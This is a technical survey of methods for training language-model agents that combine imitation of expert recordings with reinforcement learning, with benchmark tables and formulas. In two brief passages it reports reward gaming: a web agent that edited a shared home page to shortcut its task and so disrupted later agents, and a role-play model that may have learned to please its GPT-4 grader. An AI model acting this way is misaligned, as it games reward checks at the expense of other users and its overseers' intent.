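All of these methods need someone or something to judge the learner's attempts. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* describes a way to use the learner's actions when the expert is no longer available and there is no reward. At each state in the expert's recordings, the learner proposes several alternative actions, and the system tries each one and records what happens next. In the egg game, the learner might try to take the egg at the sink before finding it and read that nothing happens.

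Zhang and colleagues use these outcomes in two ways. In *implicit world modelling*, the learner first trains to predict the observation that follows each action, then trains on the expert's actions as usual. In *self-reflection*, the learner compares the outcome of the expert's action with the outcomes of its own and writes an explanation of why the expert's was better. An explanation might be that a red shirt costs $30, which exceeds the $20 budget. The learner then trains to produce both the explanation and the expert's action.

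Both methods beat cloning with all three models tested, on all eight sets of tasks. The table shows some of the success rates for the largest model, an eight-billion-parameter Llama.

| Tasks | Cloning | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| WebShop | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

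The observed outcomes matter more than the explanations themselves. When the model wrote reasons for the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to, WebShop success fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. A standard preference-learning method that simply treated the learner's alternatives as wrong answers reached 53.1% before training collapsed.

Training on the outcomes also reduces the need for expert data. On WebShop, one eighth of the recordings was enough to beat a clone trained on all of them, and on ALFWorld half was enough. On ALFWorld's unfamiliar tasks, world modelling raised success from 63.3% to 78.1%, a larger gain than on familiar tasks. This fits the idea that world modelling helps the learner handle situations the recordings don't cover.

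However, the method shows the learner only the result of a single wrong action from a state the expert visited. The learner doesn't see the state it would reach after ten wrong actions, and no one tells it what to do from there. The method also needs an environment that can return to a recorded state to try each alternative.

### What each method asks of the expert

The methods differ most in how much they ask of the expert and in what form the answer must come.

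| Method | Expert's work in one episode | Access needed | What the learner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | plays all of it | text of the actions | the expert's action at every turn, in the expert's states |
| DAgger | labels every turn | text, throughout training | the expert's action at every turn, mostly or partly in the learner's states |
| AggreVaTe | plays from a random turn to the end | control of the episode, a measure of cost | one number for one action |
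| On-policy expert corrections | plays from a random turn to the end | text, a checker | the expert's actions after the takeover |
| On-policy distillation | reads it once | token probabilities | a score for every token |
| SCoRe | reviews a failure and rewrites usually one turn | text, a checker | a corrected turn and the learner's sound ones |
| Early experience | none beyond the original recordings | an environment that can return to earlier states | the outcomes of alternative actions |

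In a 40-turn episode, DAgger needs 40 expert labels. If the expert took over at turn 15, the middle of the range Lauffer and colleagues used, it would write 25 turns. SCoRe would usually need one correction. These counts don't translate directly into expert work, because SCoRe's expert also has to find the error, and a takeover that ends in failure produces no training data.

Distillation is the natural choice when the expert is an open model and the learner can already complete some tasks, because it gives the most feedback for the least text from the expert. If the expert returns only text, the choice depends on whether the environment has a reliable checker, which on-policy expert corrections and SCoRe use to discard bad episodes. DAgger can work without one. Making one correction per failure is far less work for a human expert than labelling every turn, but the SCoRe experiments used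 only a model as the expert, and a person may take much longer to read a failed attempt than to fix it.

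## Cloning first, reinforcement learning second

Researchers usually combine imitation with reinforcement learning by first training the learner to copy recorded expert play until it succeeds at least some of the time, then letting it play on its own and train on rewards. Many call the first stage a *cold start*, although others use that term for reinforcement learning with no cloning beforehand. The second stage gives the learner practice in states it reaches itself and can make it better than the expert.

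### Why a few successes matter so much

GRPO gets a learning signal only from a useful group of attempts, one with at least one success and one failure. With eight attempts per group, all of them fail in 92% of groups at a 1% success rate, but in only $0.8^8 = 17\%$ of groups at a 20% success rate. Getting one useful group therefore takes about 104 attempts on average at 1% and about 10 at 20%. If cloning raises the success rate from 1% to 20%, the same number of attempts yields about eleven times as many useful groups.

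The alternative is to keep trying a task until an attempt succeeds. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026) note in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* that some reinforcement learning methods do this, and that it can triple the compute required on average. This does not help when the learner almost never succeeds.

The calculation assumes the same success rate on every task. An agent that averages 20% might instead solve a fifth of its tasks every time and the rest never, and then no group would be useful. Cloning therefore helps most when it gives the agent an occasional success on tasks it used to fail every time.

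### From Go to conversation

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how DeepMind trained its Go program, AlphaGo, in both stages. A network first learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions in human games, and was right 57% of the time. Reinforcement learning through self-play then produced a network that won more than 80% of its games against this clone. But AlphaGo also searched ahead through possible moves, and the clone was the better guide to which moves to explore. Silver and colleagues suggested this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

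For *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues cloned about 6,000 human demonstrations of answering questions with a text-based web browser. They then trained a reward model on people's comparisons of answers and used it to train the clone further with reinforcement learning. People preferred the further-trained model's answers to the original clone's 58% of the time. A simpler method, in which the original clone wrote 64 answers and the reward model picked one, did better. People preferred the picked answer to a single answer from the clone 68% of the time.

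Reinforcement learning depended much more on cloning in Minecraft. *Video PreTraining* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) used one model to infer players' key presses and mouse movements from about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained another to clone their play. After more cloning on the early part of the game, reinforcement learning produced an agent that made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes. Making one can take skilled players more than 20 minutes. Reinforcement learning from random weights earned almost no reward.

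*SOTOPIA-π* (2024), by Wang, Yu and colleagues, applied the recipe to language agents that role-play conversations in which each side has a goal. A seven-billion-parameter model cloned GPT-4's conversations, then trained on the best-rated of its own. This second stage, which the paper calls self-reinforcement, is a form of rejection sampling. GPT-4 rated the conversations for training and also scored the final model, giving it 5.71 out of 10 for achieving its goals, compared with 5.89 for GPT-4 itself. Human judges gave the model lower scores, so it may partly have learned to produce what GPT-4 rates highly.

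### What 1,200 expert examples added

In *TRACE*, Sun, Shi and He (2026) trained the same model with and without a cloning stage. Their agent uses Python and database queries to find out why an advertising campaign's results changed. A simulator plants one of eleven causes, or none, so a program can check the answer. When a cause affects only one segment of the audience, such as mobile users in the United States, the agent must also name the segment.

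The learner was a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters. It cloned 1,200 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.8, which had received hints on some of the harder cases. It then trained with reinforcement learning on 4,472 further simulated campaigns. The table gives results on 235 test cases.

| Training | Correct in one attempt | Correct at least once in five | Answers the checker could read | Tool calls per attempt |
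|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 37.0% | 53% | 22.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 43.4% | 71.1% | 68% | 16.0 |
| Cloning only | 63.7% | 76.2% | 100% | 10.8 |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 85.1% | 100% | 11.7 |

The untrained model's successes were concentrated on a minority of cases. If every case had a 15.9% chance of success, five attempts would include a correct one 58% of the time, but the measured figure was 37%. Cloning doubled that 37%, leaving far fewer cases on which every attempt in a group would fail.

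Part of the benefit of cloning was that the checker could read more of the answers. The model trained only by reinforcement learning was right in 64% of its readable answers (the first column divided by the third), about the same as the clone. This comparison may overstate how well reinforcement learning did, since the unreadable answers could have come mostly from hard cases. Even so, it suggests that the clone's lead had a lot to do with format and with stopping the investigation at the right time.

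Reinforcement learning helped most when the agent had to identify a segment. Accuracy rose from 71% to 92% when one attribute defined the segment, and from 4% to 27% when two did. These gains depended on a bonus that Sun and colleagues added for completely correct answers. With only a graded reward, which gave partial credit for incomplete segments, reinforcement learning lowered the clone's overall score from 63.7% to 59.6%.

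Reinforcement learning also made the agent more likely to report a cause when nothing had happened. In the 20 test cases of this kind, the clone answered correctly in 76% of attempts before reinforcement learning and 49% after.

### Starting with no language at all

In most of these experiments, the learner could already read and write before training on expert play. *ZeroHero* (Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues, 2026) instead started with tiny models with random weights and trained them on an expert's successful episodes to learn language and the game at the same time. Cloning is hard to avoid for such models because they would almost never write a valid command by chance.

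One of Sorokin and colleagues' tests is a version of ALFWorld in which the instructions leave out details, such as where an object should go, and the agent can ask for them. Clones trained on the smallest set of recordings completed 3.7–9.7% of tasks. The researchers started reinforcement learning from a better clone, a five-million-parameter model that had trained on about 32,600 expert decisions and completed half of the validation tasks. Training with PPO raised this to 93.3%. On 134 separate test tasks, the agent averaged 74.4% over three training runs, compared with 67.9% for its 26-billion-parameter expert.

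An agent that plays Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements, improved even more. The clone played from screen images and earned an average of 9.0 achievements per episode. After 50 million decisions of reinforcement learning with continued expert supervision, it earned 18.5. Extending training to a billion decisions added only 0.7.

The second stage doesn't always make the agent better than its expert. In WebShop, reinforcement learning with rewards alone reached a success rate of 50.0% in the final part of training, compared with 70% for the expert.

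A second stage can be useful without reinforcement learning. In *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good*, Huq and Madhyastha (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter model on dialogue games in three supervised stages. Cloning whole successful games let the model play 85.6% of episodes without breaking off, up from 28.6%. The quality of its play rose less, from 41.7 to 53.5 out of 100.

The next stage trained on the same games one turn at a time, giving slightly more weight to short, clean responses. The last stage added examples of correcting badly formatted answers, along with turns that a larger model had rated. Together these raised quality to 68.6, but the share of playable episodes fell slightly to 83.3%. Huq and Madhyastha didn't compare this with reinforcement learning, but their results show that careful cloning can improve decisions as well as format.

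### Dividing computing power between the stages

A trainer with a fixed budget has to divide it between expert recordings and the learner's own practice. Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, studied this choice with Llama models. The expert had 70 billion parameters and the learner eight billion, so each expert token took roughly nine times as much computation to generate. They saved the learner at regular intervals during cloning, then started reinforcement learning from each saved version. They included the expert's failed attempts when counting the computation used for cloning.

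The tasks came from MiniWoB++, a set of small web exercises, and WorkArena, a set of office tasks that Caccia and colleagues also used. Below, "familiar" tasks are unseen versions of tasks in the training set, and "new" tasks are ones the learner had not trained on.

| Training | MiniWoB++, familiar | MiniWoB++, new | WorkArena, familiar | WorkArena, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 36.4% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
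| Reinforcement learning only | 43.5% | 43.5% | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| Cloning only | 55.2% | 56.7% | 28.4% | 26.4% |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 67.2% | 63.3% | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| The expert | 63.2% | 61.9% | 36.0% | 44.0% |

Starting success rates help explain why reinforcement learning alone worked on MiniWoB++ but not on familiar WorkArena tasks. If success were spread evenly over tasks, all eight attempts in a group would fail 6% of the time at MiniWoB++'s starting rate of 29.5%, and half the time at WorkArena's 8.3%. In practice, 14 of the 33 WorkArena tasks remained completely unsolved even after both stages, because the expert couldn't demonstrate them or the learner never earned a reward on them.

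On MiniWoB++, cloning alone needed about 11 exaFLOPs ($11 \times 10^{18}$ calculations) to reach its best result. Switching to reinforcement learning partway through reached the same level with about 6. The most efficient runs switched early, but not immediately. The compute curves average only two training runs each and come from tasks of two to five steps, so the best switching point could be quite different for a 50-turn task.

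Vattikonda and colleagues sampled 1,370 configurations and found that the best settings for reinforcement learning also changed with the amount of cloning. Concentrating practice on partly mastered tasks helped an untrained agent but harmed one that had already cloned the expert. Showing the agent error messages was useful mainly without cloning. Using the same settings to compare both starting points can therefore favour one by accident.

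Reinforcement learning introduced behaviour that the task designers hadn't intended. One agent had to order hardware through a catalogue, but it edited its home page to add a direct link to the order form. The reward depended only on the result, so the episode counted as a success, even though the edit remained afterwards and disrupted later agents.

### When cloning first gained nothing

In *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (September 2026), cloning first did not raise final performance. The agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia and saving useful facts in a strict format. Its cold start used 600 successful, correctly formatted runs. The scores below are percentages of exactly correct answers over seven question sets.

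| Training of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.9 |
| Cloning only | 32.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 51.2 |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 49.5 |

The cloning stage did make training more stable. Without it, reinforcement learning occasionally collapsed and the model began to write garbled actions that the system couldn't execute, which never happened after cloning.

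The result is less surprising given the learner's starting success rate of 34.9%. If success were spread evenly across tasks, all six attempts in a group would fail only about 8% of the time. The reward also gave partial credit for answers that overlapped with the correct one, so even a group without a perfect answer could provide a training signal.

**The 600 runs also came from the untrained model itself, so they contained no skills from a stronger expert.** This tests rejection sampling as a first stage rather than cloning an expert. The recordings in *TRACE* came from a much stronger model and showed how to solve cases the learner rarely solved by itself. The two results are compatible because a capable learner may need a first stage only to keep its output orderly, while a learner that mostly fails can gain much more from an expert.

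### Fewer kinds of attempt

Cloning can also make reinforcement learning harder by reducing the variety of the learner's attempts. A common measure of variety is the *entropy* of the policy,

$$H = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid c)\,\log \pi_\theta(v \mid c),$$

where $c$ is the text so far and $v$ runs over the possible next tokens. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token, and it grows as the model spreads its probability over more options. Vattikonda and colleagues found that entropy fell sharply at the start of cloning and then declined slowly. They suggest this as one reason why clones need different settings for reinforcement learning.

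A clone can end up less varied than its expert, although in principle it should be equally varied. A training set often has only one recording per task, so a model that trains on it repeatedly can lower the loss by making each recorded token almost certain, even where the expert might easily have done something else.

This could matter for a move such as turning to the next page of results, which the WebShop clones of Lan and colleagues seldom learned. Reinforcement learning can't reward a move that doesn't appear in any attempt. If a clone turns the page in 1% of the attempts where it should, only 8% of groups of eight attempts will include a page turn. If it did so 20% of the time, 83% of groups would.

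Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SynPlanResearch-R1*, tested whether more varied recordings would help agents that answer questions by searching the web and opening pages. With an ordinary prompt, the expert, Qwen3-32B, used its tools only 1.4 times per question and almost never opened a page, so they gave it random plans of three to eight tool calls. The expert followed a plan only 28% of the time until they began each piece of its reasoning with a hint about the next step, such as considering another search. This raised the figure to 77% and the average number of tool calls to 4.4. They kept only the runs with correct answers and had Claude rewrite the hints to sound natural.

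Agents that cloned these recordings kept a higher entropy throughout reinforcement learning. They earned less reward at first than agents that had cloned ordinary recordings, but more later. Agents that had cloned ordinary recordings or skipped cloning used fewer tools throughout. Reinforcement learning increased their tool use, but not enough to make up for their low starting point.

The new eight-billion-parameter agent averaged 0.580 across seven question sets. Search-R1, an earlier reinforcement learning method, averaged 0.512. The average was 0.464 when training started from the same varied recordings but used repeated rejection sampling instead of reinforcement learning, so the second stage was also important.

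Removing the hints during data collection lowered the score on three of four groups of tasks. On WebWalkerQA, which requires finding information across linked web pages, it fell from 0.474 to 0.411. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it rose from 0.475 to 0.511, so more exploration isn't always better. Making the agent's choices less random during reinforcement learning lowered scores more, to 0.375 on WebWalkerQA and 0.414 on GPQA. Zeng and colleagues report no error bars for these comparisons, but the larger drops suggest that variety matters in both stages.

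### Choosing which clone to train further

The clone with the highest score isn't necessarily the best one to start reinforcement learning from. A clone that always solves 40% of tasks and never solves the rest scores higher than one that solves each task 30% of the time. But GRPO can't improve the first clone, because its groups of attempts at a task never contain both a success and a failure. With the second clone, 94% of groups of eight contain both.

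Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested how well a clone's score predicts its score after reinforcement learning. They trained hundreds of models on mathematics problems, using more than a million GPU hours. In one set of experiments with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the clone's score explained only 43% of the variation in the final results.

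With a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, repeated training on the same data improved the clone's score for up to four passes, but the score after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two. Training on only the shortest solutions had a similar effect. The model learned them quickly and did well at first, but gained less from reinforcement learning than models trained on a random selection.

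Kang and colleagues got better predictions from pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds. If a model has made $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ were correct, the estimate for any $k$ up to $n$ is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over tasks. With two successes in 16 attempts, for example, pass@8 is 0.77, which is the estimated chance that a group of eight would contain a success. Ranking clones by their ordinary score had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.78 with their ranking after reinforcement learning, depending on the model and experiment. For pass@64, it was 0.92 to 0.98.

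The loss on held-out solutions also predicted the final ranking well, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.94, as long as all the clones had trained on data from the same source. Caccia and colleagues found validation loss a poor guide to choosing a web agent, but they were looking for the clone that would perform best immediately, whereas Kang and colleagues were looking for the one that would improve most with reinforcement learning. A rising loss can show that a clone has memorised its training data even while its score is still going up.

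Cloning substantially raised the score of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but gave it no lasting benefit after reinforcement learning. Different amounts of cloning led to about the same final result, and repeating the data made that result worse. This resembles the search-agent result, since both models came from families that were already good at the tasks.

All of these models solved mathematics problems in a single response, and Kang and colleagues leave agents for later work. Measuring Pass@64 for agents would also take a lot of compute, because it requires at least 64 full episodes per task. A trainer could use a smaller $k$, such as the number of attempts in a GRPO group.

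### Does cloning memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

The best-known version of this claim comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). They trained models on tasks such as a card game and then changed the rules, for example by giving the face cards different values. Models trained with rewards performed better after the change than models trained to imitate worked solutions. However, *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) points out that the reward-trained models first needed supervised training to stabilise their output format.

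Later work found that the contrast depends heavily on how the supervised training is done. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that Chu and colleagues' training solutions contained no long written reasoning, and that another prominent comparison used only brief training. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that, with suitable training data, ordinary supervised fine-tuning can generalise as well as or better than reinforcement learning.

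The comparison can also be unfair if the two methods use different amounts of data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Models trained by cloning did about as well in mathematics but worse on the other tasks. However, they learned from only one correct solution per problem, while reinforcement learning used eight attempts.

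Hou and colleagues then trained the cloned models on more solutions. Using about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, nearly closed the gap. Adding about 98,000 incorrect ones, to match the total number of attempts, closed it completely, perhaps because wrong solutions still contain useful steps. Larger sets also included more of the rarer ways of solving a problem, which Hou and colleagues found useful on other kinds of task.

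The experiment shows that cloning can pass on general skills, but not that a trainer can skip reinforcement learning. The best clone trained on a mixture in which 90% of the solutions came from the model that had already been through reinforcement learning and 10% came from the larger Qwen3-14B.

Some of the apparent failure to generalise may be due to the format of the model's answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the model that cloned Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%. Random guessing would score much higher, so the scoring program probably couldn't read most of its answers. The model trained by reinforcement learning scored 45.7%.

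The web-agent results of Vattikonda and colleagues don't fit the slogan well either. Cloning raised the Llama learner's success rate on MiniWoB++ by 25.7 percentage points on familiar tasks and 20.3 on new ones, and on WorkArena by 20.1 and 22.2. Subsequent reinforcement learning added 12.0 and 6.6 points on MiniWoB++, and 7.0 and 2.4 on WorkArena. A larger share of the gain therefore carried over to new tasks with cloning than with reinforcement learning. The exact proportions are uncertain because the standard errors are about two points per score and WorkArena had only seven new tasks.

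Those new tasks, such as ordering a different device from the same catalogue, were also close to the training tasks. Cloning transferred much less in Huq and Madhyastha's dialogue games, where the final model gained 32.9 points on held-out tests in the training domain but only 6.5 outside it.

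## Imitation and reinforcement learning in one objective

Two-stage training stops using the expert recordings once reinforcement learning begins. If the cloned model fails every attempt at a task, the second stage gets no signal from that task, even when there is a recording of an expert completing it. Joint methods keep using the expert's actions during reinforcement learning. These actions can supply an extra loss, an extra attempt in the group, a starting position, text the model sees only during training, or rewards.

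### An extra loss

The simplest joint objective adds the cloning loss to the reinforcement learning loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clone}}(\theta).$$

When every attempt at a task fails, only the cloning term contributes to learning that task, however small $\lambda$ is. If some attempts succeed, the reinforcement learning term contributes too, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

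Methods differ mainly in how they choose $\lambda$. CHORD, as Yan and colleagues describe it, clones one dataset while practising on another and lowers the weight on cloning as training goes on. SRFT sets its weights from the entropy of the policy. HPT clones the expert on tasks where the learner's success rate is below a threshold and uses GRPO on the others. ReLIFT collects the tasks that the learner failed completely and runs a separate cloning step once it has enough.

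Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging SFT and RL*, use a three-way rule. Their method, DYPO, skips a problem if all attempts succeed and clones an expert solution if all fail. If the results are mixed, it combines GRPO with a term that compares successful attempts with failed ones in pairs. For the cloning step it picks at random between solutions from two expert models. Zhu and colleagues argue that with $m$ experts the squared bias is

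$$\|b_{\text{shared}}\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m},$$

where $b_{\text{shared}}$ is the error all experts have in common and $\sigma^2$ measures their individual quirks. A second expert would halve the second term. The argument treats solutions as quantities one can average, which is a stretch, because a learner that clones two different solutions learns to produce sometimes one and sometimes the other.

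### An extra attempt in the group

LUFFY, a method from 2025, adds an expert's recording to the group of the learner's own attempts at the same task. Suppose the learner fails seven times and the expert's success is the eighth attempt. The success then gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, so the group provides a learning signal that the seven failures alone would not.

The learner didn't write the expert's text and may assign low probability to much of it. Policy-gradient methods correct for text from another source with an *importance weight*, the learner's probability for a token divided by the original writer's. If the expert gave a token a probability of 0.9 and the learner gives it 0.01, the weight is 0.011, so the token barely affects the update even though the learner needs to learn it. Cloning instead gives every token a weight of 1, so a recording full of unfamiliar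 text can change the model a great deal and damage skills it already had.

LUFFY's weighting is a compromise. It treats the expert as having been certain of every token, which makes the importance weight equal to the learner's own probability $p$. It then replaces $p$ with

$$f(p) = \frac{p}{p + \gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 0.1.$$

Differentiating gives the coefficient on the gradient of the token's log-probability, $\gamma p/(p+\gamma)^2$, which the advantage then multiplies.

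| Learner's probability for the expert's token | Cloning | Weight $p$ | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Compared with the plain weight $p$, LUFFY's function strengthens the update for tokens with a probability below about 0.2 and weakens it for the rest. Very improbable tokens still receive only small updates.

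A trainer can instead divide by the probability the learner gave the token before the update. The weight then starts at 1, but GRPO's limit on how much one update can change a token's probability now applies to the expert's text. With a limit of 20% per update, raising a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 34 updates.

### Having the learner redo the expert's work

BEPA avoids much of this problem by replacing recordings of the expert with the learner's own versions. *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the method for agents that operate a desktop from screenshots. The learner, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, is a single model that writes its reasoning and its mouse and keyboard actions as one text. The expert, Agent S2, splits planning and execution into separate roles and has some actions the learner lacks.

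Across 19 tasks, the untrained learner gave 58% of the tokens in the raw expert recordings a probability below 0.2, compared with 27% of the tokens in its own attempts. Converting the recordings to the learner's format reduced the 58% to 32%.

BEPA works as follows:

1. GPT-4o condenses each successful expert recording into a short plan.
2. The untrained learner attempts the task with the plan in its prompt. It succeeded on 88 of 115 tasks, and these successes go into a store, one per task.
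3. During reinforcement learning, the learner makes eight attempts at each task without the plan.
4. If all eight fail and the store has a success for that task, the stored success replaces one of the failures.
5. If any attempt succeeds, a randomly chosen success replaces the one in the store.

The last step keeps the stored examples close to what the learner currently does. The table gives success rates on OSWorld-Verified, a set of 369 desktop tasks, 128 of which were used for training.

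| Training | Training tasks | Held-out tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 5.7% | 22.9% |
| GRPO | 58.0% | 5.3% | 23.6% |
| Cloning | 47.8% | 1.7% | 17.7% |
| Cloning, then GRPO | 39.4% | 1.7% | 14.7% |
| GRPO with a cloning loss | 53.6% | 3.5% | 20.9% |
| GRPO with converted expert recordings replacing failures | 66.5% | 1.3% | 23.9% |
| LUFFY | 65.4% | 2.2% | 24.1% |
| BEPA | 73.2% | 10.3% | 32.1% |

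LUFFY and plain replacement raised the learner's score on training tasks but lowered it on held-out tasks. BEPA raised both, and its overall score came close to the expert's 33.0%. The held-out scores are low partly because Wang and colleagues trained on 80% of the tasks that either the expert or the untrained learner could solve. Only 30 of the 241 held-out tasks (12%) were known to be solvable.

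Both parts of the method contributed. The overall score was 27.3% with the learner's versions of the expert's solutions but no refreshing of the store, and 29.7% with refreshing alone.

Improbable tokens can't fully explain why the other methods failed. Conversion had already brought the share of improbable tokens close to that in the learner's own text, yet learners trained on converted recordings still did badly on new tasks. Comparing the entire distribution of token probabilities with that of the learner's own attempts separates the methods better. The difference was 0.168 for converted recordings, 0.153 for the learner's guided versions and 0.037 for the refreshed store.

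### Starting from the expert's position

A learner can also start near the end of an expert's solution and finish the task itself. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, describe and test one such method, R³, which moves the starting point earlier as training proceeds.

In the earlier chain of eight actions, a learner with a 10% chance of getting each one right would need millions of groups of attempts for its first success. If the expert plays the first seven actions, the learner succeeds 10% of the time, and 57% of groups of eight attempts contain both a success and a failure. If practice raises the learner's accuracy on the last action to 90%, the expert then plays only six actions, and the learner's success rate is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 9\%$. Once the learner has practised the last seven actions to 90% accuracy in this way, it starts from the beginning and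 succeeds 4.8% of the time, and about a third of groups contain both a success and a failure.

The expert's actions only set up the position here, so they can be left out of the loss. But Prefix-RFT treats the expert's opening and the learner's continuation as one trajectory and trains on both, so the loss again includes expert tokens that are improbable under the learner's policy. For an agent, the environment must also reach the middle of the recorded episode reliably. The learner practises the opening last, so it may spend much of training in states it could not reach without the expert's opening.

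In Deng and colleagues' tests on competition mathematics, R³ raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average score from 24.6% to 26.6%, while ordinary reinforcement learning left it at 24.5%.

### The expert's trajectory as context

Showing the learner part of a solution while it practises creates a new mismatch, because it won't have that help later. PACT, a method from Du, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, therefore shows the expert's trajectory only after the learner has finished its attempts. The learner plays without help, and each attempt gets its reward and advantages as usual. For the update, the trainer places the expert's trajectory $e$, without its final answer, in front of the learner's attempt and recalculates the ratio that GRPO uses:

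$$r_n = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_n \mid x, e, y_{<n})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_n \mid x, e, y_{<n})},$$

where $x$ is the task, $y_n$ is a token the learner wrote and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy before the update. In effect, training makes a good action more probable for a model that has just read the expert's solution, and relies on the shared weights to carry this over to a model that hasn't. The tokens in the ratio are all the learner's own, so this part of the method doesn't push up improbable expert text.

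A cloning loss with a weight of 0.1 trains the model directly on the expert's actions. It covers each tool call in full, at a weight that falls from 0.8 towards 0.2 during training. It also covers the opening of the reasoning at each turn, but this portion shrinks until the loss covers none of the reasoning. A random 40% of tasks use ordinary reinforcement learning instead, so that the model doesn't come to depend on the extra context.

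Du and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on tasks of up to ten turns with various tools. The table shows how each part of the training contributed to the four-billion-parameter model's scores on two benchmarks. The FTRL score balances solve rate against precision, and the BFCL score is an average accuracy.

| Objective | FTRL | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 31.6 | 18.8 |
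| With the cloning loss | 30.2 | 19.4 |
| With the expert's trajectory as context | 31.9 | 19.1 |
| With both | 33.2 | 20.4 |
| With both, and ordinary reinforcement learning on 40% of tasks | 36.6 | 21.3 |

On FTRL, adding the cloning loss to plain reinforcement learning made the agent worse, but adding it together with the expert's trajectory in the context made the agent better. Removing either the expert's reasoning or the tool outputs from that trajectory lowered the score from 33.2 to about 26, below the 30.2 reached with the cloning loss and no trajectory in the context. Removing only the tool calls lowered it to 31.1. The table has no error bars, and several of the gaps are about a point, so the separate effects are less certain than the total gain.

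### Rewards for matching the expert

Deng and colleagues' own method turns the expert's actions into a reward. They cut each expert solution into steps. At each step the learner sees the task and the expert's previous steps, writes some reasoning of its own and then proposes the next action. The reward is

$$R = \frac{2M}{T},$$

where $M$ is the amount of text the two actions have in common, counted in matching blocks, and $T$ is their combined length. A badly formatted answer gets −1. GRPO then compares several proposals for the same step. The reasoning earns no reward, so the learner can think in its own words as long as it reaches a similar action.

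Partial credit gives the learner a signal even when no proposal is right, but similar text can mean very different things. A letter-by-letter comparison of "move north" and "move south" gives the wrong direction a score of 0.8, because the two share eight of their ten characters in order. Every step also starts from the expert's history, so the learner gets no practice at recovering from mistakes.

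For programming, they trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model on 134,000 steps from 5,000 successful runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It fixed 8.6% of issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 3.2% before training and 4.2% for SWE-Gym-7B, which was trained by behavioural cloning from the same base model. SWE-Gym-7B dates from 2024, before Claude 3.7 Sonnet existed, so the two models differed in expert data as well as training method.

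The expert can also score the learner's own episodes alongside an outcome reward. *Sage-A1.5* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter agent that first clones demonstrations from several areas and then trains on

$$\mathcal{L}(\tau) = \lambda_{\text{out}}(\tau)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\tau) + \lambda_{\text{proc}}(\tau)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\tau),$$

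where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}$ is the on-policy distillation loss from an expert in the relevant area. The weights depend on the episode. Where checking the result is cheap, the trainers can use the outcome alone. In machine learning engineering, a result may take hours to arrive, so they can train on the expert's token scores before the episode ends. Following instructions and reasoning over long documents can get both signals.

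The learner produces all the text in this objective, so expert recordings don't need importance weights. The final agent matched or beat its predecessor of the same size on all twelve benchmarks, but it also had new tasks and new demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the joint loss.

### Apprentice: a worked case

*APPRENTICE* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trains a single agent with cloning, labels on the learner's own states and a matching reward. The agent plays nine browser games, including Pac-Man, Chrome's dinosaur game and a fruit-matching puzzle, by viewing screenshots and using a keyboard and mouse. The game pauses every 50 milliseconds for the agent to choose an action. Each of the 45 tasks has a target, such as a score or a survival time.

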